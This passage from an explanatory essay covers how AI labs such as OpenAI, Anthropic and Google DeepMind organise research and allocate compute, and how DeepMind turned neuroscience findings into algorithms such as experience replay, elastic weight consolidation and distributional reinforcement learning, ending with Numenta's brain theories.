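The GPT series of language models grew in a similar way. The 2018 paper on the first GPT had four authors, and the model had 117 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The GPT-2 paper had six authors a year later, and the model had 1.5 billion parameters. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors in 2020, and the model had 175 billion. As the lab put more resources into language models, it dropped other work, and by 2021 it had closed its robotics team.

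Large projects raised the standing of engineers. In a university, an engineer usually supports a scientist who has the ideas. When a training run occupies thousands of processors for months, a software fault can waste more money than a bad hypothesis, so the person who finds the fault may contribute as much as anyone. OpenAI gave researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff". Brockman, an engineer without a doctorate, helped lead the *Dota* project.

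Even with this concentration, managers left some of the planning to researchers. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 until the summer of 2025, described its culture in *Reflections on OpenAI*. When he arrived and asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one. OpenAI later introduced quarterly plans. A manager told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". People started projects without asking permission, and others joined the ones that looked promising.

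Three or four prototypes of OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, existed inside the company before it decided to launch a product. It then merged two teams into a group of about eight engineers, four researchers and five others, who built Codex in seven weeks. When they needed help from experienced ChatGPT engineers, two arrived the next day. The group looks a lot like a strike team, except that the prototypes came first and the managers chose among them. Its headcount slightly understates the work involved, because the group depended on other teams' models, training data and computing systems.

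This freedom led teams to duplicate work. French-Owen found about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as managing queues, because each team had written its own. He also thought that a problem researchers considered boring or already solved probably wouldn't get any attention. His account covers one year and mostly one product, at a company that grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 while he was there. Other teams may have worked differently.

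Anthropic worked on large projects from the start. Several of its founders had worked on GPT-3, and the company has described AI research in its job advertisements as "big science", with everyone working together on a few large efforts. It too gives researchers and engineers the same title. Individuals can still start projects, however. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Tianyi Peng, a researcher at the company, set out to test whether Claude could make progress on a computer-checked proof of the theorem and got much further than he expected.

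### Compute as a form of management

French-Owen wrote that nearly every other cost at OpenAI was "a rounding error compared to GPU cost". GPUs are the processors that train and run the models. One minor feature of Codex cost as much in GPUs as the entire computing infrastructure of Segment, the software company where he had worked before. Researchers in such a lab can't get far without processors, even if their manager lets them study whatever they like, so whoever allocates the processors largely decides what the lab studies.

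Researchers usually try an idea in a small experiment first, then ask for more compute to test it on a larger model if it looks promising. The lab may eventually include it in the next main training run. French-Owen thought the best research managers were rare and extremely valuable because they could connect many separate efforts and combine them into one larger model.

Scaling laws make these decisions easier. Suppose a model's error falls by 16 per cent with each tenfold increase in size, as OpenAI's team found in 2020. If the lab's usual method gives an error of 3.00 on a small model, it should give 2.52 on a model ten times larger and about 2.12 on one a hundred times larger. A researcher with a new method can train the two smaller models with it. If the errors are 2.85 and 2.39, the advantage is holding steady, and the largest model should reach about 2.01. If the second error is 2.52,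 the advantage has disappeared, and the lab can skip the largest run. The estimate can still be wrong, and the test can miss ideas that help only very large models.

Brockman said in 2025 that OpenAI's senior leaders divide the compute between research and products, and that the chief scientist and the head of research then divide the research share. He called the process painful because people kept bringing him good ideas that needed more processors than the company had.

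Even a team that had been publicly promised compute had to compete with other teams for it. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team studying how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned the following May and wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

How much compute a lab should leave for exploration depends on what it thinks is missing. Bob McGrew, who used to run research at OpenAI, argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that AGI needs only three main ingredients, which already exist: transformers, training on vast amounts of data, and reasoning. If he's right, a lab should put most of its compute into improving those three. Hassabis told Manyika that he would not be surprised if a few more breakthroughs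 as important as the transformer were needed, and that his lab therefore pursued scaling and new ideas in parallel. In that case, a lab that acted on McGrew's view could use most of its compute to refine an incomplete design.

### Shared code and working pace at Google

Google had a similar problem before it merged Google Brain and DeepMind in 2023. Each lab trained its own large language models on its own share of the company's chips. Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Brain, later recalled writing a one-page memo in which he called it stupid to split compute, people and ideas this way. Google DeepMind (2023) promised greater speed and simpler decisions when it announced the merger.

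Many people expected the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain to fail because the main offices, in London and California, were eight time zones apart. TBPN Digest reports Mallaby's view that it worked largely because Hassabis applied the strike-team method to Gemini. Brain had never had anything like a strike team. Researchers from both labs moved to a shared codebase and worked towards one family of models. Within two and a half years, Gemini was ahead of OpenAI's models on the main tests.

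Hassabis said in April 2026 that the merged lab had had to return to its "startup or entrepreneurial roots", according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026). Staff with 20 or 30 years in the industry told him it was the most intense environment they had seen. DeepMind's management improved at the same time as it gained access to much more compute, which makes Mallaby's explanation hard to test.

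A strike team is supposed to be temporary, but Gemini has no obvious end, since each model leads to the next. Concentrating effort on Gemini also did not guarantee speed. Nolan reported that by August 2026 the next main model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its original June launch date.

### AI agents as research staff

Until recently, a bigger project needed more people. AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools and work through a long task, have begun to change that. In Peng's Fermat project, one researcher and dozens of agents took 11 days to write 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

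In early attempts, the agents lost track of what others had done and stopped working together effectively, as human teams sometimes do. Peng moved them to Prove2Me, a platform he and colleagues had built at Columbia University. It linked each statement to the smaller statements that would prove it, so an agent could look up which pieces were ready to work on. It also kept each proof in a separate file, so agents did not interfere with each other's work.

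*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic then tried the task with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing them. One agent led the other 999 and split up the work. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes, and they put finished proofs in a common code repository, where a grader checked them. They finished in 28.7 hours. They generated a third as much text as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long.

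The second team had an easier job because Anthropic gave it 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first proof. A proof also suits agents unusually well, because it divides into parts and a computer can check each part. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and answers, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as equals. Having one lead and 999 helpers avoided much of that difficulty.

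Most AI research is messier than a proof, and somebody has to choose which experiments to run. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models make that choice. They built eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or training a small language model. The model they were testing designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code in every test. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end processor. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

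The measure is the amount of compute each needs to reach the same score:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{compute used by the expert}}{\text{compute used by the model}}$$

If the expert needs 40 hours of processor time and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3. The uncertainty range, 1.15 to 4.37, was entirely above the human standard. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

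For a lab short of processors, choosing experiments twice as well is worth about as much as running each one twice as fast. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of the compute used, improved more slowly, doubling only about every 15 months. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The best human researchers measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check.

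The tasks had clear scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also examined 540 of the models' entries and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' entries had none either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

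TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, on which even experts often disagree. Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare pairs of research proposals, and estimated that other researchers would agree with their choices about 77 per cent of the time. Models seem worse at choosing problems than at designing experiments. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the field but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

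Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes a rough division of work in which people set the strategy and Claude carries it out in a shared workspace. One researcher can now take on a project that once needed a whole team, which makes it easier to explore ideas without waiting for a manager to assign staff. But when Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, storage or processing power.

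## How DeepMind turned neuroscience into algorithms

DeepMind gave neuroscience its own research group. The lab's leaders hoped that knowledge of brains would help them choose which algorithms to try, though they were not trying to copy a brain. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) argued that studying the human brain should narrow the search for a design that works, because the number of possible designs for an intelligent machine is vast, probably very few of them work, and the brain is the only proof that any design can produce general intelligence.

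DeepMind's researchers expected neuroscience to inspire new algorithms. Psychologists, for instance, have long described human working memory as a controller that uses separate stores. In 2016 DeepMind built a neural network that similarly had a controller and a separate memory it could read from and write to, and the network learned to find the shortest route across a map like that of an underground railway. The researchers also thought neuroscience could validate existing algorithms. They argued that if the brain uses something similar to an algorithm, that algorithm is more likely to belong in a general intelligence, and a lab has reason to keep improving it even when early results are disappointing.

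DeepMind's researchers did not always distinguish between neuroscience findings that inspired an algorithm and later findings that could only validate it, so the dates of the findings and the algorithms are worth checking.

The neuroscientist David Marr described three levels for studying a system such as the brain: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry it out. Hassabis and colleagues wanted to borrow problems and procedures, and paid little attention to the physical parts. They contrasted this with the Blue Brain Project, which tried to simulate neural circuits in detail. Numenta and Vicarious also kept closer to the brain's structure than DeepMind did.

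The case for using neuroscience to validate algorithms is weaker than the case for using it to inspire them. Brain cells are slow, and a human brain has to run on about 20 watts, so it may rely on methods that make little sense on a computer. Hassabis and colleagues partly allowed for this by treating biology as a guide, and wrote that "what works is ultimately all that matters". They also admitted that neuroscience had rarely given AI a complete solution, and had usually suggested a question or a first lead.

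### The neuroscience group

DeepMind staffed the group with people who knew both fields. Some of them kept university posts, including Dharshan Kumaran at University College London and Christopher Summerfield at Oxford. Matthew Botvinick, a qualified psychiatrist, had spent 20 years in universities before he joined DeepMind in 2016, according to iCivics' *Matthew Botvinick*. By 2020 he was its director of neuroscience research, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Matt Botvinick*. Jane Wang had moved from a doctorate in applied physics to research in cognitive neuroscience. CogX's *Jane Wang* describes her job as creating new models of reinforcement learning inspired by that field.

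Members of the group wrote papers with DeepMind's machine-learning researchers and with neuroscientists elsewhere. They also studied neural networks the way neuroscientists study brains. In 2018 Botvinick and three colleagues deleted units from networks that recognised images, much as a surgeon might damage part of an animal's brain to learn what it does. Some units responded to only one recognisable thing, such as cats. Deleting those units did no more harm than deleting units with no obvious meaning, so studying only the easily interpreted units would have missed much of what the networks relied on.

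DeepMind does not seem to have announced the group's end, but its senior members moved on to other work. Botvinick became a technology and policy adviser at DeepMind and then joined Anthropic, where he leads work on AI and the rule of law. Summerfield became a research director at the British government's AI Security Institute. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 DeepMind had organised itself closely around Gemini. A group whose ideas took years to produce results would have fitted poorly into such a lab.

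### Experience replay

The hippocampus is a structure deep in the brain that helps record new events. It contains place cells, each of which fires when an animal is in a particular spot. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another. When the rat rests or sleeps afterwards, the same cells fire again in sequence but much faster, which neuroscientists call replay.

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed a reason why the brain replays memories. They argued that the hippocampus can store an event after a single exposure, while the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly from many examples. Replay lets the neocortex practise new memories mixed with old ones, without overwriting the old ones. Kumaran and Hassabis later worked with McClelland to extend the theory. Hassabis thought it would probably continue to provide a framework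 for AGI research, according to Neuroscience News' *How Insights into Human Learning Can Foster Smarter Artificial Intelligence*.

DeepMind used a form of replay in the deep Q-network (DQN), the program that learned *Pong* and other Atari games. DQN is based on Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins invented in 1989. A Q-learning program keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the total future reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each move it corrects the estimate:

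$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward from the move and $s'$ is the new situation. The term with "max" is the value of the best move available there. The number $\gamma$, which DeepMind set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less, and $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the program estimated a move at 5 points, the move won 1, and the best next move is estimated at 6. The updated calculation gives 1 + 0.99 × 6, or 6.94. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the estimate rises from 5 to about 5.19.

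Atari games can produce too many different screens to list in a table of estimates. DQN therefore used a neural network that took in the last four screens and estimated the value of each possible move. Training adjusted the network's weights, the strengths of its connections, to shrink the difference in the square brackets.

Neural networks had often made Q-learning unstable. Successive screens are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order learns almost the same thing repeatedly. The program's current behaviour also determines what it sees next. If it usually moves left, it mostly sees situations on the left-hand side of the screen and adapts only to those. Its estimates can then swing back and forth or grow without limit.

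To prevent this, DQN kept a memory of the latest million frames. Each entry recorded a situation, a move, the reward and the situation that followed. The program learned from batches of 32 entries picked at random, so one batch could mix moments from many games. This broke up the runs of similar screens and averaged the learning over much of the program's past behaviour. The program could also learn from the same experience several times. DeepMind added a second copy of the network, updated only at intervals, to supply the values of the next situation. Without it, every adjustment to the network would have changed the target used to train it.

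In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) tried the method on seven games. It beat earlier learning programs on six and a human expert on three. It averaged 168 points against the human's 31 in *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, but 1,952 against the human's 18,900 in *Q\*bert*, which rewards longer plans.

Two years later, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues reported results for 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. DQN beat the best earlier methods on 43 of them and got more than 75 per cent of a professional games tester's score on 29. The percentage counts random play as zero, so if random play earns 20 points and the tester earns 100, a program needs 80 points to reach 75 per cent. The team called that level human, which was a little generous. DQN made no progress in *Montezuma's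 Revenge*, where a player must carry out a long series of correct moves before earning any points.

The team also trained DQN on five games for ten million frames with replay, the second network or both switched off. These were its highest average scores:

| Game | Full DQN | No second network | No replay | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 317 | 241 | 10 | 3 |
| *Enduro* | 1,006 | 831 | 142 | 29 |
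| *River Raid* | 7,447 | 4,103 | 2,868 | 1,453 |
| *Seaquest* | 2,894 | 823 | 1,003 | 276 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,089 | 826 | 373 | 302 |

Removing replay cost DQN about 97 per cent of its *Breakout* score. Replay mattered more than the second network in every game except *Seaquest*.

Lin (1991), in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, named experience replay as a way to speed up learning four years before McClelland and his colleagues published their theory of the brain's memory systems. The dates therefore do not support Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), who called replay "neurobiologically inspired" in *From Pixels to Actions*, or the 2017 review, which said that theories of the brain's memory systems had "directly inspired" it. Long-Ji Lin was a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who tested his programs in a simulated world of food, obstacles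 and moving enemies. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, gave a practical reason for replay. Ordinary programs used each experience once and threw it away, which was wasteful because some experiences were rare and others, such as those involving damage, were harmful to repeat.

Experience replay came from computer science. DeepMind's 2013 paper credits Lin for it and cites no neuroscience for it. The 2015 paper does mention the hippocampus. Kumaran helped write that paper, but its list of contributions doesn't include him among the people who conceived the project or developed the algorithm. Hassabis had studied the hippocampus for his doctorate, which may have made the team readier to try Lin's method.

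Lin wrote that replay could work better in reverse order. If a program moves from A to B to C and then finds food, replaying the steps forwards gives value only to C on the first pass, because the program updates B while C is still worthless. Replaying them backwards gives value to C, then B, then A in one pass. In 2006, years after Lin wrote this, David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported that the place cells of resting rats replay recent runs in reverse, which makes replay a good example of validation.

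DeepMind later improved replay by repeating the more informative experiences more often. In *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), Tom Schaul and colleagues reported that this method beat random replay on 41 of 49 games. Hassabis and colleagues compared it with evidence that the hippocampus favours events that brought large rewards. The match is loose, because Schaul's program favoured experiences that it had predicted badly, including those that turned out worse than expected. DeepMind's 2013 paper had already suggested a similar approach, based on a 1993 planning method called prioritized sweeping.

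### Episodic control

DQN learned slowly. It trained on each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, while the professional tester practised for about two hours. One reason is that each correction changes the network only slightly, so a program that finds a winning move by chance may need to train on it many times before its behaviour changes.

Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan had proposed a faster method in 2007, based on a theory of what the hippocampus might do. An animal new to a place has poor estimates of what each action is worth and no reliable map. They argued that it would do better to remember what it did the last time things went well and repeat it. They supported this with mathematics and simulations, not recordings from the hippocampus.

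Nine years later Charles Blundell and colleagues at DeepMind turned the idea into a program in *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016). At the end of each game, the program looks back at every situation it met and works out the total reward $R$ that followed. For each action it stores the best total it has ever seen:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \max\{\,Q(s,a),\; R\,\}$$

In a new situation, the program finds the most similar ones in its memory, averages their stored values for each action, and takes the action with the highest average. It can repeat a success after a single example.

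In all five Atari games the team tested, the program learned faster than DQN and related methods early in training. Some of those methods later overtook it on two of the games. Lengyel and Dayan had predicted this pattern, since remembered successes help most when experience is scarce.

The neuroscience clearly came first in this case, and the people involved knew one another. Hassabis co-wrote the 2016 paper, which thanks Dayan for discussions. Dayan led the Gatsby Unit at the time, and DeepMind's founders already had friends there.

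The method has two weaknesses. It stores the best result of each action rather than the average, so a lucky result can make an action look better than it is. An action that earns 10 points once in ten tries and nothing otherwise is worth 1 point on average, but the program stores it as 10. It also cannot combine separate memories. Suppose it once went from A to B and then to a dead end, and another time from D to B and then to a prize worth 10 points. It still values the move from A to B at zero, because no journey that began at A reached the prize.

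Prioritized sweeping avoids both problems. It keeps a record of where each action leads, and when the value of one situation changes, it updates the situations that lead to it, starting with those most affected. *Is prioritized sweeping the better episodic control?* (2017) showed that the two methods are equally efficient if no two paths meet and nothing happens by chance. In other environments, prioritized sweeping did better with the same memory and computing time. The comparison used small problems, where a program can keep an exact record of where actions lead, but this is much harder with Atari screens.

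Researchers now often use episodic memory to support ordinary training instead of replacing it. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning with Expanded State-reward Space* (2024) describes the usual approach: a program averages the results of similar past situations and uses that average to guide the training of a network like DQN's. This is close to the combination of fast and slow learning that Hassabis and colleagues hoped for.

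### Elastic weight consolidation

DeepMind trained a new network for each Atari game. If a single network learns *Pong* and then *Breakout*, the second round of training changes weights the network needs for *Pong*, and it loses that skill. Researchers have called this catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s.

Animals mostly keep old skills when they learn new ones, and experiments on mice suggested how. Brain cells receive many of their signals at tiny bumps called spines. When a mouse learns a new movement, some spines grow, and the growth can last for months while the mouse learns other things. In 2015 Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues used light to shrink the spines that had recently grown, and the mice lost the skill. The brain seems to protect old skills by making some connections harder to change.

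James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind copied this protection in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the error that a network tries to reduce when it learns task B after task A:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,\left(\theta_i - \theta^{*}_{A,i}\right)^2$$

$L_B$ is the network's error on task B, $\theta_i$ is one of its weights, and $\theta^{*}_{A,i}$ is the value that weight had after the network learned task A. $F_i$ measures how much the network's answers on task A depend on the weight. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty protects old skills overall. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

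For example, two weights might both be 0 after task A, and training on task B alone, with an error of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$ for each, would move them both to 1. If $\lambda$ is 1, each weight instead settles at $1/(1+F)$. A weight that mattered a great deal for task A, with $F = 9$, moves only to 0.1, while one that hardly mattered, with $F = 0.25$, moves to 0.8. The network therefore learns task B mostly by changing weights that mattered little for task A.

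Kirkpatrick's team had one network learn ten Atari games in turn, returning to each several times. With ordinary training, it could not retain more than about one game's worth of skill. Adding the penalty let it learn to play several, though it still scored below ten separate networks, one for each game.

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the approach on pictures of handwritten digits, which they scrambled or rotated to make new tasks. The penalty greatly reduced forgetting but made the network slightly worse at learning new tasks, as one would expect when the penalty strongly discourages changes to some of the network's weights.

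The mouse studies appeared between 2009 and 2015 and the algorithm followed in 2016, so this is the clearest case of inspiration. The experiments suggested that a network should protect some connections, but the formula for identifying them came from statistics. *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)* (Aich, 2021) works through the theory, which treats everything the network learned from task A as a prior belief about its weights. A bell curve approximates that belief, and the curve is narrow for weights that matter.

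The approximation causes problems. Ferenc Huszár pointed out in 2018 that the published method counts the earliest tasks more than once when a network learns three or more. A 2021 review, *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks*, called the method promising but found several unresolved questions about its theory and wider use.

### Meta-reinforcement learning

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that monkeys could learn how to learn. He showed each monkey two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food, for several trials. Then he brought out a new pair. At first the monkeys took many trials to settle on the right object. After a few hundred pairs they nearly always chose correctly on the second trial, because their first choice had revealed which object hid the food.

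Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind produced similar behaviour in a program in 2016. They used a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one step to the next and so acts as a short-term memory. At each step the network also received its last action and the reward that followed.

Suppose the network plays two slot machines for 100 turns, then gets a new pair with different odds. Ordinary reinforcement learning slowly adjusts the network's weights over thousands of pairs. Because the odds keep changing, memorising them doesn't help, and the network can earn more only by getting better at finding out which machine pays more. The researchers then freeze the weights, but the network still tries both machines in each new pair and moves to the better one. It can do this because it has learned a learning procedure that runs in its activity.

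A team from OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley published nearly the same method in the same month. Computer scientists had already trained recurrent networks to learn in this way by 2001.

In 2018 Wang, Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the brain does something similar. Brain cells release the chemical dopamine in response to unexpected rewards, among other things. In this theory, dopamine slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that plays a large part in planning, and the prefrontal cortex can then learn a new task quickly through its own activity. A network built on this principle matched the results of several earlier experiments on animals and people, including a version of Harlow's.

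A later experiment supported part of the theory. In 2023 Ryoma Hattori and colleagues trained mice on a task in which the better of two choices kept changing. When they blocked changes to connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, the mice did not get better at the task over many sessions. Expert mice could still learn from trial to trial with the same block, but they learned less well when the researchers silenced activity in the area. These results are roughly what one would expect if slow changes to connections produce a faster form of learning that depends on neural activity.

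In meta-reinforcement learning, slow training produces a network that can learn new tasks quickly. DeepMind published the algorithm two years before its theory that the prefrontal cortex works in a similar way. Harlow's experiments with monkeys supplied the general idea, but the 2017 review listed the method among the ways AI might help neuroscience. When OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, it compared the model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt to the fast learning in such a system, though nobody had designed GPT-3 to imitate the prefrontal cortex.

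### Dopamine and the spread of rewards

Neuroscientists had used ideas from AI before DeepMind existed. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed an early form of modern reinforcement learning while studying how animals learn. If a dog learns that a bell signals food, and then that a light signals the bell, the light alone will excite it. Their work led to methods that learn from the difference between successive predictions, as in the bracketed term of the Q-learning formula.

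In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the firing of dopamine cells in monkeys rises and falls much like this difference. The cells fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once the monkey has learned that a signal comes before the juice, they fire at the signal instead, and if the juice doesn't arrive, they fall quiet. This convinced many neuroscientists that the brain uses something like the algorithm.

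The standard algorithm predicts only the average of future rewards. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind published a program that predicted how likely each possible total was. It could distinguish 5 points every time from 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise, although both average 5. Across 57 Atari games its median score was 178 per cent of the human level, against 79 per cent for the original DQN. Their reasons for the design were mathematical and did not draw on dopamine research.

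Later work showed that many simple learners can represent this spread of rewards together, if each responds differently to good and bad surprises. Suppose a reward is 1 or 0 with equal chance, and a learner's prediction is $V$. When the reward is 1, the learner raises its prediction by $a(1-V)$. When the reward is 0, it lowers the prediction by $bV$. The prediction stops drifting when the average rise equals the average fall:

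$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a(1-V) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,bV \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

A balanced learner, with $a$ equal to $b$, settles at the average, 0.5. An optimist that reacts three times as strongly to good surprises as to bad ones settles at 0.75, and a pessimist with the opposite bias settles at 0.25. If the reward is always exactly 0.5, all three settle at 0.5, because there are no more surprises once they reach it. The gap between their predictions therefore reflects how much the reward varies.

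Dabney, Botvinick and colleagues looked for such disagreement in the brain. Their 2020 paper in *Nature* used recordings that Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard had made of several dozen dopamine cells in mice. The mice had received drinks of seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, in an unpredictable order. If every cell predicted the same average, all of them should have switched from reduced to increased firing at about the same drink size.

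Instead, the cells switched at different sizes. A medium drink made some cells fire more, signalling a reward better than expected, and others fire less, signalling a worse one. The cells that needed a larger drink before they increased their firing also tended to react more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, as the formula predicts for optimists. Using only the cells' responses, the team could roughly reconstruct how often each size of drink had occurred.

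Other mechanisms might produce a similar pattern. Kenway Louie showed in 2022 that cells that measure each reward against a reference level, as many sensory cells do with their inputs, would also react unequally to good and bad surprises. But in 2025 Adam Lowet, Uchida and colleagues found stronger evidence that the brain tracks the spread of possible rewards. They varied the average reward and the spread separately, and cells in the striatum, a region that receives dopamine, responded to the spread. Damaging the dopamine supply disrupted these signals but not those for the average.

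The algorithm came three years before the comparison with dopamine, so this is validation in the sense Hassabis and colleagues meant. They had expected validation to help a lab decide where to put its effort, but the method had already worked well on Atari games, and DeepMind did not need the mouse data to justify continuing. Neuroscientists gained more, because they got a new explanation for differences between cells that might otherwise have looked like noise.

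### The grid-cell network

In 2005 Edvard and May-Britt Moser's laboratory in Norway reported that some cells near the rat's hippocampus fire at many evenly spaced points as the animal moves. The points form a triangular grid across the floor. Many neuroscientists think these grid cells help an animal keep track of its position from its own movements. Hassabis and colleagues pointed to evidence that people might use a similar code to organise abstract knowledge, though they thought the idea needed much more research.

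DeepMind researchers and neuroscientists at University College London trained a recurrent network to track a simulated rat's position in a square box. The network received the rat's speed and turning, and had to predict the activity of simulated place cells and of cells that signal which way the head is facing. Andrea Banino and colleagues reported in 2018 that about a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns that nobody had programmed in.

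The researchers then gave the network to a program that learned to find goals in virtual mazes. The program did better than similar programs without the network, and better than an expert human player. When a door that had been shut during training was opened, the program took the shortcut. Switching off the most grid-like units made it worse at finding its way. The team argued that the results supported the view that real grid cells help animals head straight for a goal.

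Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged the first part of this work in 2022. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position. Nearly 90 per cent learned the task, but only about a tenth of those developed even one grid-like unit. The result depended heavily on the simulated place cells that the networks had to predict. Grids appeared mainly when these cells all had the same width and a particular shape, with a ring of reduced activity around the centre. Real place cells vary much more, and the grids tended to vanish when the simulated ones varied too.

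If that is right, the need to track position does not by itself produce grid cells, and researchers who hoped to find them had, perhaps unintentionally, chosen settings that produced them. Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues replied that their own theory had already predicted which kinds of place cell lead to grids, so a search that mostly used other kinds was bound to find few. Their reply explains why grids appear in some networks, but not why a brain with irregular place cells would have them.

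The program found its goals and took shortcuts in the mazes whether or not a rat's brain forms grid cells for the same reason as the network. This was enough for a lab that wanted a machine that could navigate, but it makes the network much weaker evidence about the brain.

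## Labs that modelled the brain or the mind more closely

Numenta, Vicarious and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) each began with a theory of how the brain or the mind works, and chose research to fit it. DeepMind had never tied itself to one theory of the brain, so it could drop an idea from neuroscience whenever another method worked better.

### Numenta

Jeff Hawkins co-founded Numenta in 2005 to reverse-engineer the neocortex, according to the Computer History Museum's *Jeff Hawkins*. He was already known for his work on handheld computers at Palm and Handspring. His co-founders were Donna Dubinsky, who had run both companies, and Dileep George, a Stanford graduate student. Hawkins and Dubinsky supplied much of the money, so Numenta could spend years on theory without having to please outside investors.

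The regions of the neocortex that handle sight, touch and speech look much the same under a microscope. Hawkins took this as a sign that every part of the neocortex runs the same basic procedure, as the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle had proposed in 1978. Hawkins thought the procedure was to remember sequences and predict what comes next.

Hawkins and Subutai Ahmad described Numenta's sequence-memory model in full in 2016. A typical version has 2,048 columns of 32 cells, and each input, such as a note in a tune, activates about 40 columns. Each cell is connected to cells in other columns and becomes primed if enough of them fired one step earlier. When the next note arrives, the primed cells in the columns it activates fire first and stop the other cells in those columns from firing. If a column has no primed cell, all 32 fire, which marks the note as unexpected. The model then strengthens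 the connections that led to correct predictions and weakens those that led to wrong ones.

When the model learns two tunes, A–B–C–D and X–B–C–Y, the note B activates the same 40 columns in both, but different cells in those columns fire after A than after X. The difference carries over to C, so the model predicts D in the first tune and Y in the second. With one active cell out of 32 in each of 40 columns, the model could represent the same note in $32^{40}$, or about $10^{60}$, different contexts.

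Numenta's researchers tested the model by having it predict taxi demand in New York. It predicted about as well as an established type of recurrent network and adapted faster when the pattern changed. The company also used the model in software it sold for detecting unusual activity on computer servers. But the model never matched ordinary deep learning on images or language.

Hawkins later extended the theory to objects. In the Thousand Brains theory, the neocortex consists of many thousands of columns, each of which builds its own models of whole objects. A column that receives signals from one fingertip combines what the finger feels with where the finger is on the object, perhaps using something like grid cells to track position. One touch is rarely enough to identify the object. If the index finger's column has narrowed the possibilities to a mug, a bowl or a jar, and the thumb's column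 to a mug or a kettle, the columns can combine these possibilities, which the theory calls voting, and identify the mug without another movement.

Numenta turned this work into an independent nonprofit, the Thousand Brains Project, in January 2025. Numenta announced that the project had seven full-time employees under Viviane Clay, with Hawkins as an adviser and board member. Numenta had already released the code for anyone to use, and it promised not to enforce the related patents. The project's software, Monty, learns by moving a sensor over objects, and its published tests include recognising 77 household objects in a simulator. The project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025) lists its aims for 2026 as attracting more contributors, building a platform and adding abilities.

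A team of seven is too small to show whether the theory would work at the scale of a large language model. Numenta itself had 20 employees at the time. It now sells software that makes transformers cheaper to run, although Hawkins had hoped to replace that kind of AI.
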